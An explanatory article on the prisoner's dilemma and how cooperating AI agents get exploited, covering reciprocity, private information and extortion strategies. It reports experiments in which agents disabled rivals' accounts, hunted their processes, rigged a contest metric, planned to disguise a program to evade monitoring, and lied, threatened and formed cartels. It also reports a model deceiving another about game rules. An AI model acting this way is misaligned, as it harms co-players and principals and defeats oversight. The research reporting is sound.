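# How cooperating AI agents are exploited through the prisoner's dilemma and private information, and what protects them

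## The prisoner's dilemma, repeated play and the meaning of exploitation

The prisoner's dilemma is a game for two players in which each does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but if both betray, both end up worse off than if neither had. Game theorists have studied it since 1950 as the simplest model of why self-interested parties fail to work together. It now matters for AI agents (systems that choose actions towards a goal) too, because they have begun to trade, negotiate and write software alongside agents that work for someone else. Many are language-model agents, in which a large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, makes the decisions. The person or organisation an agent acts for is its principal, and the other agent in an interaction is its co-player.

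Two agents with different principals seldom have identical or completely opposed goals. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) calls such settings mixed-motive. It defines conflict as any outcome in these settings that wastes a possible gain, meaning that one agent could do better without another doing worse. This definition covers wars, lawsuits and two prisoners who both confess.

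### The story and the numbers

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the game now called the prisoner's dilemma in early 1950 at the RAND Corporation, a think tank that worked on military strategy, and had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row. That May, the mathematician Albert Tucker added the story about prisoners to explain the game to an audience at Stanford. *Does the Prisoner's Dilemma Refute the Coase Theorem?* (Guerra-Pujol and Martínez-García, 2014) quotes his one-page handout, in which police hold two men separately and offer each the same terms. If only one confesses, he gets a reward of one unit and the other pays a fine of two. If both confess, each pays a fine of one. If neither confesses, both go free.

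Staying silent means cooperating with the partner, and confessing means defecting. Adding 2 to each of Tucker's numbers removes the minus signs without changing any preferences. The table shows the resulting payoffs, with the agent's first and the co-player's second. All the worked examples use these standard payoffs.

| | Co-player cooperates | Co-player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
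| **Agent defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Ordinary trade can have the same payoffs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) describes two people who each own a cap and would prefer the other's. Two purchasing agents could be in the same position, each holding a delivery slot worth 1 to its own firm and 2 to the other. If both hand over their slots, each firm gets 2, and if both keep them, each gets 1. If only one agent hands over its slot, its firm gets nothing and the other firm gets 3. Any market for mutually beneficial exchange has to overcome or avoid this problem.

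Defecting gives an agent 3 instead of 2 if its co-player cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if its co-player defects. Defection is therefore the dominant move, meaning that it gives a higher score whatever the co-player does. The co-player can reason in the same way, so both defect and both get 1. Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, a combination of moves from which no player can gain by changing its own move while the other's stays the same. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because either player could get 3 by switching to defection.

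The argument holds even if each player knows only its own payoffs, so full openness about what each side wants would not help. Greater intelligence would not help either, at least in a single round between players that care only about their own payoffs, because an agent that is better at finding its best reply defects more reliably.

### Playing again

If the players will meet again, they have a reason to cooperate, because a betrayal now can hurt the betrayer later. In theory, though, they still defect in every round if both know which round is the last. Both defect in the last round because no later round follows. Nothing they do in the round before can then affect the last one, so they defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first.

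The backward-induction argument for defecting fails when no round is known to be the last. Suppose the game continues after each round with probability δ, the continuation probability, and otherwise stops. At δ = 0.9 a game lasts ten rounds on average, and at δ = 0.5 it lasts two. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John Nash described this set-up in his comments on a draft of Flood's report, along with a strategy that makes use of it: cooperate until the co-player defects once, then defect for ever.

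Does it pay to betray a co-player that follows this strategy? An agent that always cooperates expects

2 + 2δ + 2δ² + … = 2/(1−δ).

An agent that defects at once gets 3 in the first round and 1 in every later round, which comes to

3 + δ + δ² + … = 3 + δ/(1−δ).

So cooperation holds when 2/(1−δ) ≥ 3 + δ/(1−δ). Multiplying both sides by 1−δ gives 2 ≥ 3 − 2δ, or δ ≥ 1/2. With the standard payoffs, a 50% chance of another round is just enough to sustain cooperation. The threat is also credible, because defecting is each side's best reply once it expects the other to defect.

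Repetition makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it, because two agents that always defect are also in equilibrium at every value of δ.

People roughly follow this logic. In *Facing the Grim Truth*, Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2021) told volunteers that the program they were playing against would retaliate permanently if they defected. The payoffs differed from the standard ones but gave the same threshold of one half. Cooperation in the first round rose from 9.5% of decisions at δ = 0.1 to 76% at δ = 0.7. Yet 52% of the volunteers went back to cooperating at least once after they had defected, which could only lose them points against this program.

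A conditional cooperator is an agent that cooperates as long as its co-player does. The harshest kind responds to defection with permanent retaliation. Tit for tat, which copies the co-player's last move, is milder.

### Whose agents, and why they clash

Agents that serve different principals can face the dilemma even when neither malfunctions. An agent that faithfully serves its own firm will try to get the payoff of 3, and so will the other agent. Hammond and colleagues argue more generally that aligning each agent with its own principal does not prevent conflict if the principals' interests diverge. Delegation might even increase the speed and scale of conflict, since the incentives behind a dispute also give each side a reason to deploy an agent that will win it.

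Repeated play may also be a weaker remedy for software agents than for people. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), a set of experiments with its Claude models, points out that agents enter a market with no reputation to lose and no colleagues who remember them, and that operators can copy or repurpose them at will. If an agent can betray a partner and return under another name, the continuation probability it faces may be close to zero, even if the two firms have a long business relationship.

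Agents that share a principal can also end up in conflict. In one of the experiments, Anthropic had three copies of the same model port one piece of server software from Python, each to a different language. None knew at first that the others existed. With every model tested, the agents soon mistook one another for saboteurs and retaliated, disabling accounts and writing scripts that hunted down rival processes. With Mythos 5, 98% of 120 runs ended in a truce. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended when one agent locked the others out or were still unresolved after the four hours allowed.

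Training could have a similar effect to the clashing instructions in that experiment, according to Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, a post for the Cooperative AI Foundation. If a developer rewards each agent for its share of a team's result, the agent gains by letting others do the work, claiming false credit and obscuring its own contribution so that nobody can steal it. This is a prediction about training methods that laboratories may adopt, and Anderson has no measurements of it. The effects of competitive training are better documented. After Anthropic trained Claude on business tasks and on resisting hostile agents, the model lied, threatened rivals and formed cartels in a simulated vending business. This behaviour disappeared once the company dropped that training.

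### What one agent knows and the other does not

The single-round prisoner's dilemma arises even when the agents hide nothing from each other. Private information begins to matter when agents bargain, or when they rely on retaliation to keep each other honest. An information asymmetry exists when one agent knows something relevant to a joint decision that another does not, and a selfish agent has an ongoing reason to preserve this advantage. Economists usually distinguish hidden information, which a party holds before the deal, from hidden action, which it takes afterwards. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) applies this distinction to AI agents. To explain how cooperation is exploited, it helps to divide hidden information further into price limits and intentions, because hiding each causes a different kind of harm.

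**Price limits.** A reservation price is the most a buyer will pay or the least a seller will accept, and the gap between the two is the surplus. Suppose a seller's agent will accept no less than 60, must make one final offer, and believes the buyer's limit is equally likely to be 70 or 100. Asking 70 guarantees a gain of 10, while asking 100 gains 40 half the time, or 20 on average, so the agent asks 100. If the buyer's limit is in fact 70, the deal fails even though both sides could have profited and neither agent lied or made a mistake. Hammond and colleagues stress that such failures come from incentives rather than a lack of ability, so better models may not remove them. If the buyer's agent instead reveals that its limit is 100, the seller's agent can ask for just under 100 and take almost all of the surplus.

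**Intentions.** In several of Anthropic's runs with Mythos 5, the three agents agreed to settle their dispute with a performance contest. The agent whose target language was Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and in its private reasoning it warned itself not to be seen as "metric shopping". The others lost and conceded gracefully. Doubt about intentions also makes cooperation harder to sustain in repeated play. If an agent thinks its co-player is equally likely to be a permanent retaliator or a constant defector, playing the retaliator's strategy does at least as well as constant defection only if 2 + δ ≥ 4 − 2δ. This raises the threshold for δ from 1/2 to 2/3.

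**Actions taken.** One Opus 4.6 agent in the same experiment planned to have its Rust program report itself as TypeScript so that a rival's monitoring script would leave it alone. In ordinary delegation, a subordinate agent's actions can easily go unnoticed without any disguise. Rauba and colleagues list material that only the subordinate has read, reasoning it does not show, and checks that take the supervisor about as much effort as doing the job itself. A player can retaliate only against defections it notices. If a co-player detects each defection only with probability q, cooperation under permanent retaliation requires δ ≥ 1/(1+q). The threshold is the familiar 1/2 with perfect detection and rises to 0.8 when three defections in four go unnoticed.

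Private information can do harm even when no agent gains by withholding it. Anthropic split the facts of a decision among four cooperating agents so that the facts all four had favoured the wrong option. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly in about 85% of cases and groups of other models in 17 to 36%, while a single agent with all the facts was nearly always right.

### Two different harms

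An agent exploits a co-player when it gains at the co-player's expense, leaving the co-player with less than it could guarantee itself or well below an equal share of the joint gain. In the table, an agent can guarantee itself at least 1 by defecting. If it cooperates and its co-player defects, it gets 0, which is less than that minimum.

The other part of the definition covers slower forms of abuse. If an agent always cooperates with a co-player that defects every fourth round, the victim averages 1.5 a round and the exploiter 2.25. Compared with mutual defection, the victim gains 0.5 and the exploiter 1.25. Because the victim still gains, it may have no reason to leave. A buyer with a limit of 100 that pays 98 to a seller who would have taken 60 is in the same position, keeping only 2 of the surplus of 40. How far below an equal share counts as "well below" is a matter of judgement.

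Manipulation into defection means changing an agent's payoffs or beliefs so that it betrays a partner it would otherwise have cooperated with. In the table, this appears as a move from 2, 2 towards 1, 1 that benefits somebody outside the game, such as the prosecutor in Tucker's story.

A small bribe can be enough to end cooperation. For two permanent retaliators at δ = 0.6, continued cooperation is worth 2/0.4 = 5 to each, and an immediate betrayal is worth 3 + 0.6/0.4 = 4.5. An outsider can therefore make betrayal more profitable by offering one of them slightly more than 0.5 for a single defection. The betrayed partner then expects 1.5 instead of 5, and the pair together earn 6 instead of 10, excluding the bribe. A false message can have the same effect without any payment. If the agent comes to believe that δ is only 0.4, it will value cooperation at about 3.3 and betrayal at about 3.7,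 so it will defect.

Many failures involve neither harm. When Anthropic had its agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which they could talk, they all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same moment, which ruined their scores. That is conflict in Hammond's sense, but no agent exploited another and no outsider arranged it.

The two harms need separate treatment because a defence against one can make an agent more vulnerable to the other. Making a trusting agent more suspicious, for example, makes it harder to exploit but easier to persuade that its partner is about to cheat.

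### Where the views divide

Researchers disagree about where the weakness lies, and five views compete.

- A sound strategy protects the agent that uses it, because prompt retaliation leaves a co-player little to gain from abuse.
- Any agent that adapts to its co-player can be led, since a co-player that understands how it learns can choose what to teach it.
- Power belongs to whoever sets the payoffs and controls the messages, and that party can split partners who would otherwise have cooperated.
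- Cooperation becomes safe only under different rules, such as binding payments between agents or a third party to which both hand their decision.
- Agents that can read each other's decision rules can cooperate safely even if they meet only once.

They disagree on three questions of fact: whether today's language-model agents are too trusting or too quick to defect, whether the agent that is better informed or more capable wins, and whether rules or dispositions do more to prevent abuse.

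## The case that an agent's own strategy can protect it

An agent that repeatedly meets the same co-player and can see its moves may be able to cooperate safely without outside help, by following a strategy that makes exploiting it unprofitable. Permanent retaliation is one such strategy, but it ends cooperation for good after a single defection, even an accidental one. The best-known evidence that a milder strategy is enough comes from two computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980.

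### Axelrod's tournaments

Axelrod (1980), in *Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, reported the first tournament. Researchers who had studied the game submitted 14 programs, and each program played 200 rounds against every other program, a copy of itself and a program that moved at random. In each round, two programs that both cooperated earned 3 points each, and two that both defected earned 1 each. If only one defected, it earned 5 and the program that cooperated got 0. Two programs that cooperated in every round would therefore earn 600 points each.

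Anatol Rapoport submitted tit for tat, the simplest entry, and it won. *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* (Amnon Rapoport, Seale and Colman, 2015) reprints the full score table. Tit for tat averaged 504 points a match, and the random program came last with 276. The top eight programs were all "nice", meaning they did not defect first, at least until the closing rounds.

Tit for tat won again in the second tournament, which Axelrod (1980) described in *More Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma*. The 62 entrants could study the results of the first tournament before they wrote their programs, and they no longer knew how long a match would last.

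In *The Evolution of Cooperation*, Axelrod attributes this success to four properties. Tit for tat never defects first, answers a defection at once, returns to cooperation as soon as its co-player does, and is simple enough for the co-player to recognise. The value of answering quickly surprised Axelrod, who had believed that one should be slow to anger. He concluded that the longer a defection goes unanswered, the more likely the co-player is to decide that defecting is worthwhile.

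Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, got the surviving Fortran code to run and replayed the tournament, which tit for tat had originally won, 25,000 times. Tit for tat won 63% of the replays, and a program by Otto Borufsen won 31%. Rapoport and colleagues found weaker support for tit for tat when they reexamined the first tournament. They split its 15 programs into three pools of five, in every possible way, and held a final among the pool winners. Tit for tat won only 11% of these contests. When they matched the eight nice programs against one another, it tied for last place. Its first place therefore depended a good deal on the other entrants and the scoring, and neither tournament proves that it is the best strategy in general.

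### What a co-player can take from tit for tat

For an agent that wants protection, limiting its losses matters more than coming first. Tit for tat defects only in the round after its co-player defects, so it answers each defection with exactly one of its own, except a defection in the final round. Rounds in which both make the same move add equally to both scores. A co-player can therefore finish ahead by at most the score gap from one unanswered defection, which is 3 points with the standard payoffs, however long the match lasts.

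Tit for tat also cannot fall far below the total it could guarantee itself by always defecting, which is 1 point per round. Against a constant defector it gets 0 in the first round and 1 in every later round, so it finishes one point short of that total. No co-player can push it further below, because between any two rounds in which only the co-player defects, there is a round in which only tit for tat defects and gets 3.

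Tit for tat also gives a selfish co-player a reason to cooperate. A co-player that defects gains 1 point at once and loses 2 points in the next round, whatever it plays then. It comes out ahead only if 1 > 2δ, so cooperation holds from δ = 1/2 upwards, the same threshold as under permanent retaliation. A co-player that defects every fourth round scores well against an unconditional cooperator, but against tit for tat it averages only 1.75 points per round, less than the 2 it would get by always cooperating.

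### When a move is misread

All of this assumes that agents see each other's moves correctly and never make mistakes. A match between tit for tat and Joss, an entry that played the same way but sometimes defected unprovoked, shows what can happen when those conditions fail. Joss won by 230 points to 225, a margin of one defection, when each could have scored 600.

Suppose that agents A and B both play tit for tat, and that B misreads A's cooperation in round 2 as a defection.

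| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A's move** | cooperate | cooperate | cooperate | defect | cooperate | defect |
| **B's move** | cooperate | cooperate | defect | cooperate | defect | cooperate |
| **Payoffs (A, B)** | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 3, 0 | 0, 3 | 3, 0 |

Each agent now gets 0 and 3 in turn, an average of 1.5 instead of 2, until another mistake either restores cooperation or locks both into mutual defection. If both keep making random errors at a constant rate, the pair spends a quarter of its time in each of the four cells of the payoff table in the long run, and the average is again 1.5. A lower error rate means the pair takes longer to reach that average.

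Knight and colleagues found a similar fragility when they flipped 1% of moves at random in the second tournament. The share of cooperative moves fell from 75% to 65%, and tit for tat dropped out of the top ten. The comparison is a little unfair, since the entrants had not known to prepare for errors.

**Generous tit for tat** ends such feuds by forgiving each defection with some probability g. If g is 1/3, the two agents retaliate twice on average before one of them lets a defection pass. But the same generosity makes defection cheaper, because the expected punishment falls from 2δ to 2δ(1−g). A selfish co-player still prefers to cooperate only if

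g ≤ 1 − 1/(2δ).

An agent can forgive up to 44% of defections at δ = 0.9, but only 17% at δ = 0.6, without making defection worthwhile for its co-player. Even within that limit, a co-player that defects anyway does damage. With g = 1/3, a constant defector averages 1.67 points a round and its victim 0.67. Tit for tat loses one point to such a co-player over a whole match, whereas the generous version loses a third of a point every round.

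**Tit for two tats** retaliates only after two defections in a row, so one misread move has no effect on it. An exploiter that knows this can defect every second round. The exploiter then averages 2.5 and the victim averages 1, which is no more than the victim could have got by always defecting. Axelrod found that tit for two tats would have won his first tournament if anyone had entered it. In the second tournament, more programs exploited its slow retaliation, and it finished well behind tit for tat.

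Borufsen's program usually played like tit for tat, but it could forgive to end alternating retaliation. Every 25 rounds it also checked its co-player and switched to defection if the co-player looked random or mostly hostile. With 1% errors it came 10th, ahead of tit for tat. When Knight and colleagues ran all the original entries in a field of 272 programs without errors, it came 16th, the highest of the originals. Researchers had trained most of the leading strategies by machine, and these seem to have done well partly by exploiting weaker ones. A hand-written rule can limit an agent's losses, but how much it should forgive depends on how often moves go wrong and who else is playing.

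### Cooperation when the end is known

In theory, two selfish players who know which round is the last will defect from the start. David Kreps, Paul Milgrom, John Roberts and Robert Wilson showed in 1982 that this holds only if each player is certain that the other is selfish. In one of their models, a player thinks there is a small chance that the other is committed to tit for tat, and that is enough to sustain cooperation for most of a long game.

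A simplified calculation with the standard payoffs shows why so little doubt is needed. Let the match last N rounds, and suppose that the co-player plays tit for tat with probability p and otherwise defects throughout. The agent could defect in every round. Alternatively, it could test its co-player by cooperating until it meets a defection and then defecting for good, with a defection in the last round in any case. Against a constant defector, the test costs 1 point, which the agent loses in the first round. Against tit for tat, it earns 2N + 1 instead of N + 2, a gain of N − 1. So the test is worthwhile if

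p(N − 1) ≥ 1 − p, or p ≥ 1/N.

In a match of a hundred rounds, a 1% chance of meeting tit for tat is enough.

A selfish co-player can make the same calculation. If it defects early, it reveals that it is selfish and gets about 1 a round from then on, instead of the 2 it would get by imitating tit for tat. So it imitates, and two selfish players cooperate. Near the end, little future cooperation is left to protect, and the imitator defects. Kreps and his co-authors proved that the number of rounds with a defection has an upper limit that depends on the payoffs and the size of the doubt but not on the length of the game, so the players spend a larger share of a longer game cooperating.

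Doubt about intentions can therefore make cooperation possible in a game of known length, even though it makes cooperation harder to sustain in an open-ended one. The drawback is that a long record of good behaviour does not distinguish a committed reciprocator from an imitator. Two of the "nice" programs in Axelrod's first tournament beat tit for tat by 600 to 595, the score that results from cooperating for 198 rounds and defecting in the last two. A late betrayal does little damage when every round has the same stakes, but it could do a lot if the last deal is also the largest.

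### Training the disposition into a language model

A developer can try to train such a rule into a language-model agent instead of writing it by hand. In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024) fine-tuned a small model, Gemma 2 with two billion parameters, on the repeated prisoner's dilemma. They used reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward, and based the reward on moral theories as well as on the game's payoffs.

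Their utilitarian reward is the sum of both players' payoffs. With the standard payoffs, cooperating raises this sum from 3 to 4 if the co-player cooperates and from 2 to 3 if it defects, so cooperating always earns the higher reward. The model they trained on this reward did cooperate whatever its co-player had done. A constant defector would therefore exploit it in every round, leaving it with a payoff of 0 each time.

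Tennant and colleagues' deontological reward, which judges the act itself, penalises the model for defecting against a co-player that has just cooperated. They also combined this penalty with the ordinary payoff, which should suit an agent that has to protect itself. With the standard payoffs, any penalty above 1 outweighs the gain from betraying a cooperator, while defecting against a defector carries no penalty, so the resulting strategy would be close to tit for tat. They also showed that moral rewards can make a model unlearn a selfish strategy.

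It is uncertain how far such training carries over to other situations. Tennant and colleagues found that some of the moral strategies transferred to other simple two-player games, but *MoralReason* (2025) argues that these games are too similar to the training game to prove much. The utilitarian model's vulnerability is not unique to one experiment. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) concludes from earlier work that ethical constraints can encourage cooperation but also make a model easier for selfish agents to exploit.

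Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, tried to train models both to cooperate and to defend themselves. They first showed that, without special care, models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families all became greedy when copies of a model played each other and each copy was rewarded for its own payoff. This happened in three different games.

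Their remedy, Advantage Alignment, changes how much credit each move gets. A move's advantage is how much better things went after it than they do on average. Ordinary training strengthens a move in proportion to the agent's own advantage, A. The new method also takes account of the co-player's advantage, B, so that the credit for a move in round t is

Aₜ + βγBₜ × (a weighted sum of the agent's own earlier advantages),

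where β sets the strength of the extra term and γ < 1 gives recent rounds more weight. If the agent has been doing well, the sum is positive and training reinforces moves that help the co-player. If it has been doing badly, the sum is negative and training reinforces moves that hurt the co-player. Reciprocity therefore emerges without anybody specifying tit for tat. In the prisoner's dilemma, with Axelrod's payoffs, agents trained with the extra term averaged 2.96 out of a possible 3 against each other. Without it they averaged 1.0, the payoff of mutual defection.

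The hardest of the three games, Trust-and-Split, includes private information. Two agents divide ten coins in each of ten rounds. Each gets a secret rock-paper-scissors hand, and the agent with the winning hand values each coin at 10 while the other values it at 1. They exchange one message each and then claim coins at the same time. If the claims total more than ten, the game divides the coins in proportion to them. Honest agents that give every coin to whoever values it more average 50 a round, and agents that always claim everything average 27.5. The table shows what the agent in each row earned per round against each kind of co-player. The reciprocators are the agents from Advantage Alignment, and the unconditional cooperators are agents that learned to maximise the joint payoff.

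| | Against a reciprocator | Against an unconditional cooperator | Against a greedy agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reciprocator** | 41.6 | 44.9 | 26.2 |
| **Unconditional cooperator** | 37.1 | 49.9 | 17.5 |
| **Greedy agent** | 30.0 | 50.6 | 27.5 |

An agent can guarantee itself 27.5 points on average by claiming all the coins every time. Against greedy co-players, unconditional cooperators earned 10 points less than that, but reciprocators earned only 1.3 less. The reciprocators also took some advantage of unconditional cooperators, earning 44.9 against them and leaving them 37.1, whereas tit for tat never takes advantage of a co-player that always cooperates.

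Piche and colleagues then trained new agents to beat a fixed opponent. A Qwen model with seven billion parameters learned to exploit GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger OpenAI model running with little reasoning, partly by claiming that scissors beat rock, which the larger model accepted. When the opponent was a reciprocator, the new agents found nothing to exploit and learned to cooperate, because that earned them the most.

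The method is not yet dependable. Two of the eight training runs ended in greedy play, and in all three attempts to apply the same settings to another model, Olmo 3, the model ended up producing malformed text. Training also requires access to the co-player's rewards, although the finished agent doesn't need it. An instruction to play tit for tat worked in the prisoner's dilemma but did not produce robust cooperation in the two more complex games, where the agent has to judge what counts as a defection.

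### Strategies that language models write

A principal could also ask a language model to write a complete strategy in advance, so that somebody can read and test it before using it. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, did this with two models from 2024, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They asked each model for 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies under each of three styles of prompt, turned the strategies into programs, and had the programs play matches of 1,000 rounds. The cooperative and neutral strategies mostly resembled tit for tat.

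To see which attitude would spread, they simulated a population of 12 players. For every match, each player drew a strategy that matched its attitude. After each tournament, they copied one player, chosen with probability proportional to its score, and the copy replaced a player chosen at random. This continued until only one attitude remained. Starting from equal numbers of each attitude, aggression would take over in a third of the runs by chance alone. With GPT-4o and the plainest prompt, it took over in 14%, and with Claude in 4%.

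The outcome depended heavily on the starting mix. When eight of the 12 players began as aggressive, aggression took over in 66% of the GPT-4o runs, about the same as its initial share. Aggression survived because cooperative strategies averaged 1.55 a round against aggressive ones, while aggressive strategies averaged 1.81 against each other, so no player gained by being the first to turn cooperative. This changed when the researchers had GPT-4o criticise and rewrite its strategies. Cooperative strategies then averaged 2.53 against aggressive ones, more than the 2.20 that aggressive strategies averaged against each other.

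Errors weakened the cooperators here too. Under the plainest prompt, two of Claude's cooperative strategies averaged 2.99 against each other without errors, but 2.07 when each move had a 10% chance of being flipped. In most settings, errors also led aggressive strategies to take over more often. Willis and colleagues suggest that errors make aggression harder to detect, because a co-player cannot tell a deliberate defection from an accidental one.

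### Would a selfish owner want such an agent?

One objection is that a good disposition helps only if developers and users choose to install it, and nothing requires them to. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) describes how to fine-tune GPT-4o as either a purely selfish player or a moral one by changing the examples it learns from. Piche and colleagues found that ordinary training can produce greedy agents, so a developer who gives the matter no thought may get one by accident.

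A retaliating agent, or reciprocator, can also serve an owner who cares about nobody else, and the results from Trust-and-Split make it possible to estimate when. If the co-player is a reciprocator, the owner earns 41.6 points with a reciprocator and 30.0 with a greedy agent. If the co-player is greedy, the owner earns 26.2 with a reciprocator and 27.5 with a greedy agent. Choosing a reciprocator therefore gains 11.6 points in the first case and loses 1.3 in the second, so it is the better choice on average once about one co-player in ten is a reciprocator. That figure is rough because the scores varied a lot between training runs. The estimate fits Axelrod's argument that cooperation can start from a small cluster of reciprocators, even among defectors, provided that they meet each other often enough.

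Unconditional cooperators weaken this incentive. A greedy agent earns 50.6 from them, while a reciprocator earns 44.9. In a population of reciprocators and unconditional cooperators, reciprocators have to make up about a third before a selfish owner would choose one over a greedy agent. An agent that trusts everybody therefore harms its own principal and also other people, because it makes greedy agents more profitable to deploy against them.

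The reply also depends on owners wanting a high score rather than a higher score than their rivals. Tit for tat can never outscore a co-player, and when Rapoport and colleagues ranked the programs in Axelrod's first tournament by matches won, it came last. In the experiments of Willis and colleagues, an aggressive GPT-4o strategy earned 2.09 against a cooperative one, compared with the 3.00 that two cooperative strategies earned with each other, but it held its co-player to 1.55. A firm trying to drive a competitor out of the market might accept a lower score to keep its competitor's lower still.

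Even an owner who cares only about their own score may do better with extortion than with reciprocity if the other agent adjusts its play to whatever earns it more. An extortion strategy guarantees that its user's gain above the mutual-defection payoff is a fixed multiple of the other agent's gain, and it can lead an agent that adapts in this way to cooperate on unequal terms.

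## The case that an agent which adapts can be steered

An agent that adapts can be steered by a co-player that foresees how it will adapt. The agent moves towards whatever earns it more, which depends partly on what the co-player does. The co-player can therefore make a poor deal the best one available, and the agent will move towards that deal by itself. This makes adapting a weaker defence than it seems, even though an agent that adapts should soon stop cooperating with anyone who abuses it.

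### How one player can force an unequal split

Press and Dyson (2012) showed in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* that many simple strategies can impose an unfair division in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, although game theorists had generally assumed that none could. Their strategies depend only on the outcome of the previous round, so each consists of four probabilities of cooperating, one for each possible outcome. The table gives an extortion strategy with a factor of 2 for the standard payoffs.

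| Outcome of the previous round | Probability that the extortioner cooperates |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 0.8 |
| Only the extortioner cooperated | 0 |
| Only the co-player cooperated | 0.8 |
| Both defected | 0 |

This extortioner answers every defection with a defection but returns only 80% of its co-player's cooperative moves. Over a long match, it therefore cooperates 80% as often as its co-player does. With the standard payoffs, cooperating always costs a player 1 point and gives the other player 2. If the co-player cooperates in a share c of the rounds, the extortioner averages

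1 − 0.8c + 2c = 1 + 1.2c

points a round, and the co-player averages

1 − c + 1.6c = 1 + 0.6c.

The extortioner's gain above the mutual-defection payoff of 1 is always twice the co-player's. If the co-player always cooperates, it gets 1.6 and the extortioner gets 2.2, while if it always defects, both get 1. The co-player's average payoff rises the more often it cooperates, so its best reply is to cooperate fully, and each increase in its payoff raises the extortioner's by twice as much.

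A short argument shows why this kind of control does not depend on the co-player's strategy. Over a long match, a player cooperates in practically the same share of rounds whether the count starts at the first round or the second. Let v with two letters stand for the share of rounds with each outcome, with the extortioner's move first. The extortioner cooperates in a share v(CC) + v(CD) of the rounds. According to its four probabilities, it also cooperates in a share 0.8v(CC) + 0.8v(DC). Setting the two equal and multiplying by 5 gives

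v(CC) + 5v(CD) − 4v(DC) = 0.

The numbers 1, 5 and −4 are the values, in different outcomes, of twice the co-player's gain minus the extortioner's gain. For example, when only the extortioner cooperates, the co-player gains 2 and the extortioner loses 1, which gives 2 × 2 − (−1) = 5. The equation therefore means that the extortioner's average gain is double the co-player's. With other probabilities, a player can force other linear relations between the two scores. Press and Dyson call strategies that do this zero-determinant strategies because their own proof sets a determinant to zero.

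A longer memory does not help the co-player avoid being steered. Press and Dyson proved that against a player who remembers only the last round, any strategy with a longer memory produces the same scores as some strategy that also remembers only the last round.

An extortioner can take only so much, because it must leave its victim an incentive to cooperate. With a factor of 3, the extortioner gets at most 2.29 and the victim 1.43. With a factor of 10, the extortioner gets at most 2.43 and the victim 1.14. As the factor grows, the extortioner's score approaches 2.5 and the victim's approaches 1, the point at which the victim gains nothing by cooperating.

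Some zero-determinant strategies fix the co-player's score. With the standard payoffs, a player that cooperates with probability 2/3 after mutual cooperation, 0 after being betrayed, 1 after betraying and 1/3 after mutual defection holds its co-player's average score at 1.5, whatever the co-player does. By switching slowly between such strategies, a player can raise the co-player's score after behaviour it wants and lower it after anything else. Press and Dyson point out that the player could reward any pattern in the co-player's last thousand moves. The player could therefore train a learner much as an animal trainer does, using only its own moves.

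They also simulated a co-player that improved its score in small steps against an extortioner with a factor of 5. With Axelrod's payoffs, the learner ended up cooperating fully in every simulation, scoring 1.59 a round while the extortioner scored 3.94. They did not prove that this always happens.

A victim that realises the extortioner might change course can also refuse to cooperate in the hope of a better offer, as in the ultimatum game, where one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other can accept or leave both with nothing. With a factor of 2, refusing lowers the victim's payoff by 0.6 a round compared with giving in, and the extortioner's by 1.2. If the extortioner then agrees to cooperate fairly, the victim gets 0.4 a round more than it would by giving in, so it takes fifteen fair rounds to make up for ten rounds of refusal. But refusal achieves nothing if the extortioner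 has fixed its strategy and will not change it in response.

### Extortion in a population

Extortion does badly once it becomes common. If two extortioners each cooperate only 80% as often as the other, neither can cooperate at all in the long run, so both get a payoff of 1. In a population of these extortioners, a newcomer that always cooperates earns 1.6 from each of them, more than they earn from one another. Adami and Hintze (2012) conclude in *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* that extortion is not evolutionarily stable for any finite extortion factor.

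Adami and Hintze also matched a zero-determinant strategy against Pavlov, which repeats its last move after a good result and switches after a bad one. With Axelrod's payoffs, Pavlov lost every match against it, earning 2 points a round to its 2.45. But Pavlov still drove the zero-determinant strategy to extinction from any starting mix of the two, because Pavlov players earn 3 points a round each when they meet each other.

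Evolution seems to favour the opposite of extortion. Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, simulated populations of 100 players that started as extortioners and tended to copy whoever was doing well. They evolved towards generous strategies, which share the full gains of cooperation with a cooperative co-player and take the larger loss when cooperation is incomplete. One example is tit for tat with a 20% chance of forgiving each defection. With the standard payoffs, each defection by the co-player lowers this strategy's score by twice as much as the co-player's own, so it is the mirror image of the extortioner in the table. Extortion succeeded only in very small populations.

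These results suggest that extortion is unlikely to spread by imitation, but they don't protect an agent that has already met an extortioner. They also don't cover extortioners that recognise one another. Adami and Hintze found that a zero-determinant strategy can be stable if its users carry a tag, cooperate with others that carry it and exploit everyone else. They expected this advantage to be short-lived in nature, because rivals would evolve to counteract the tag. But a company that sells agents could give all of them a tag and change it whenever rivals copied it.

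### Refusing to give in

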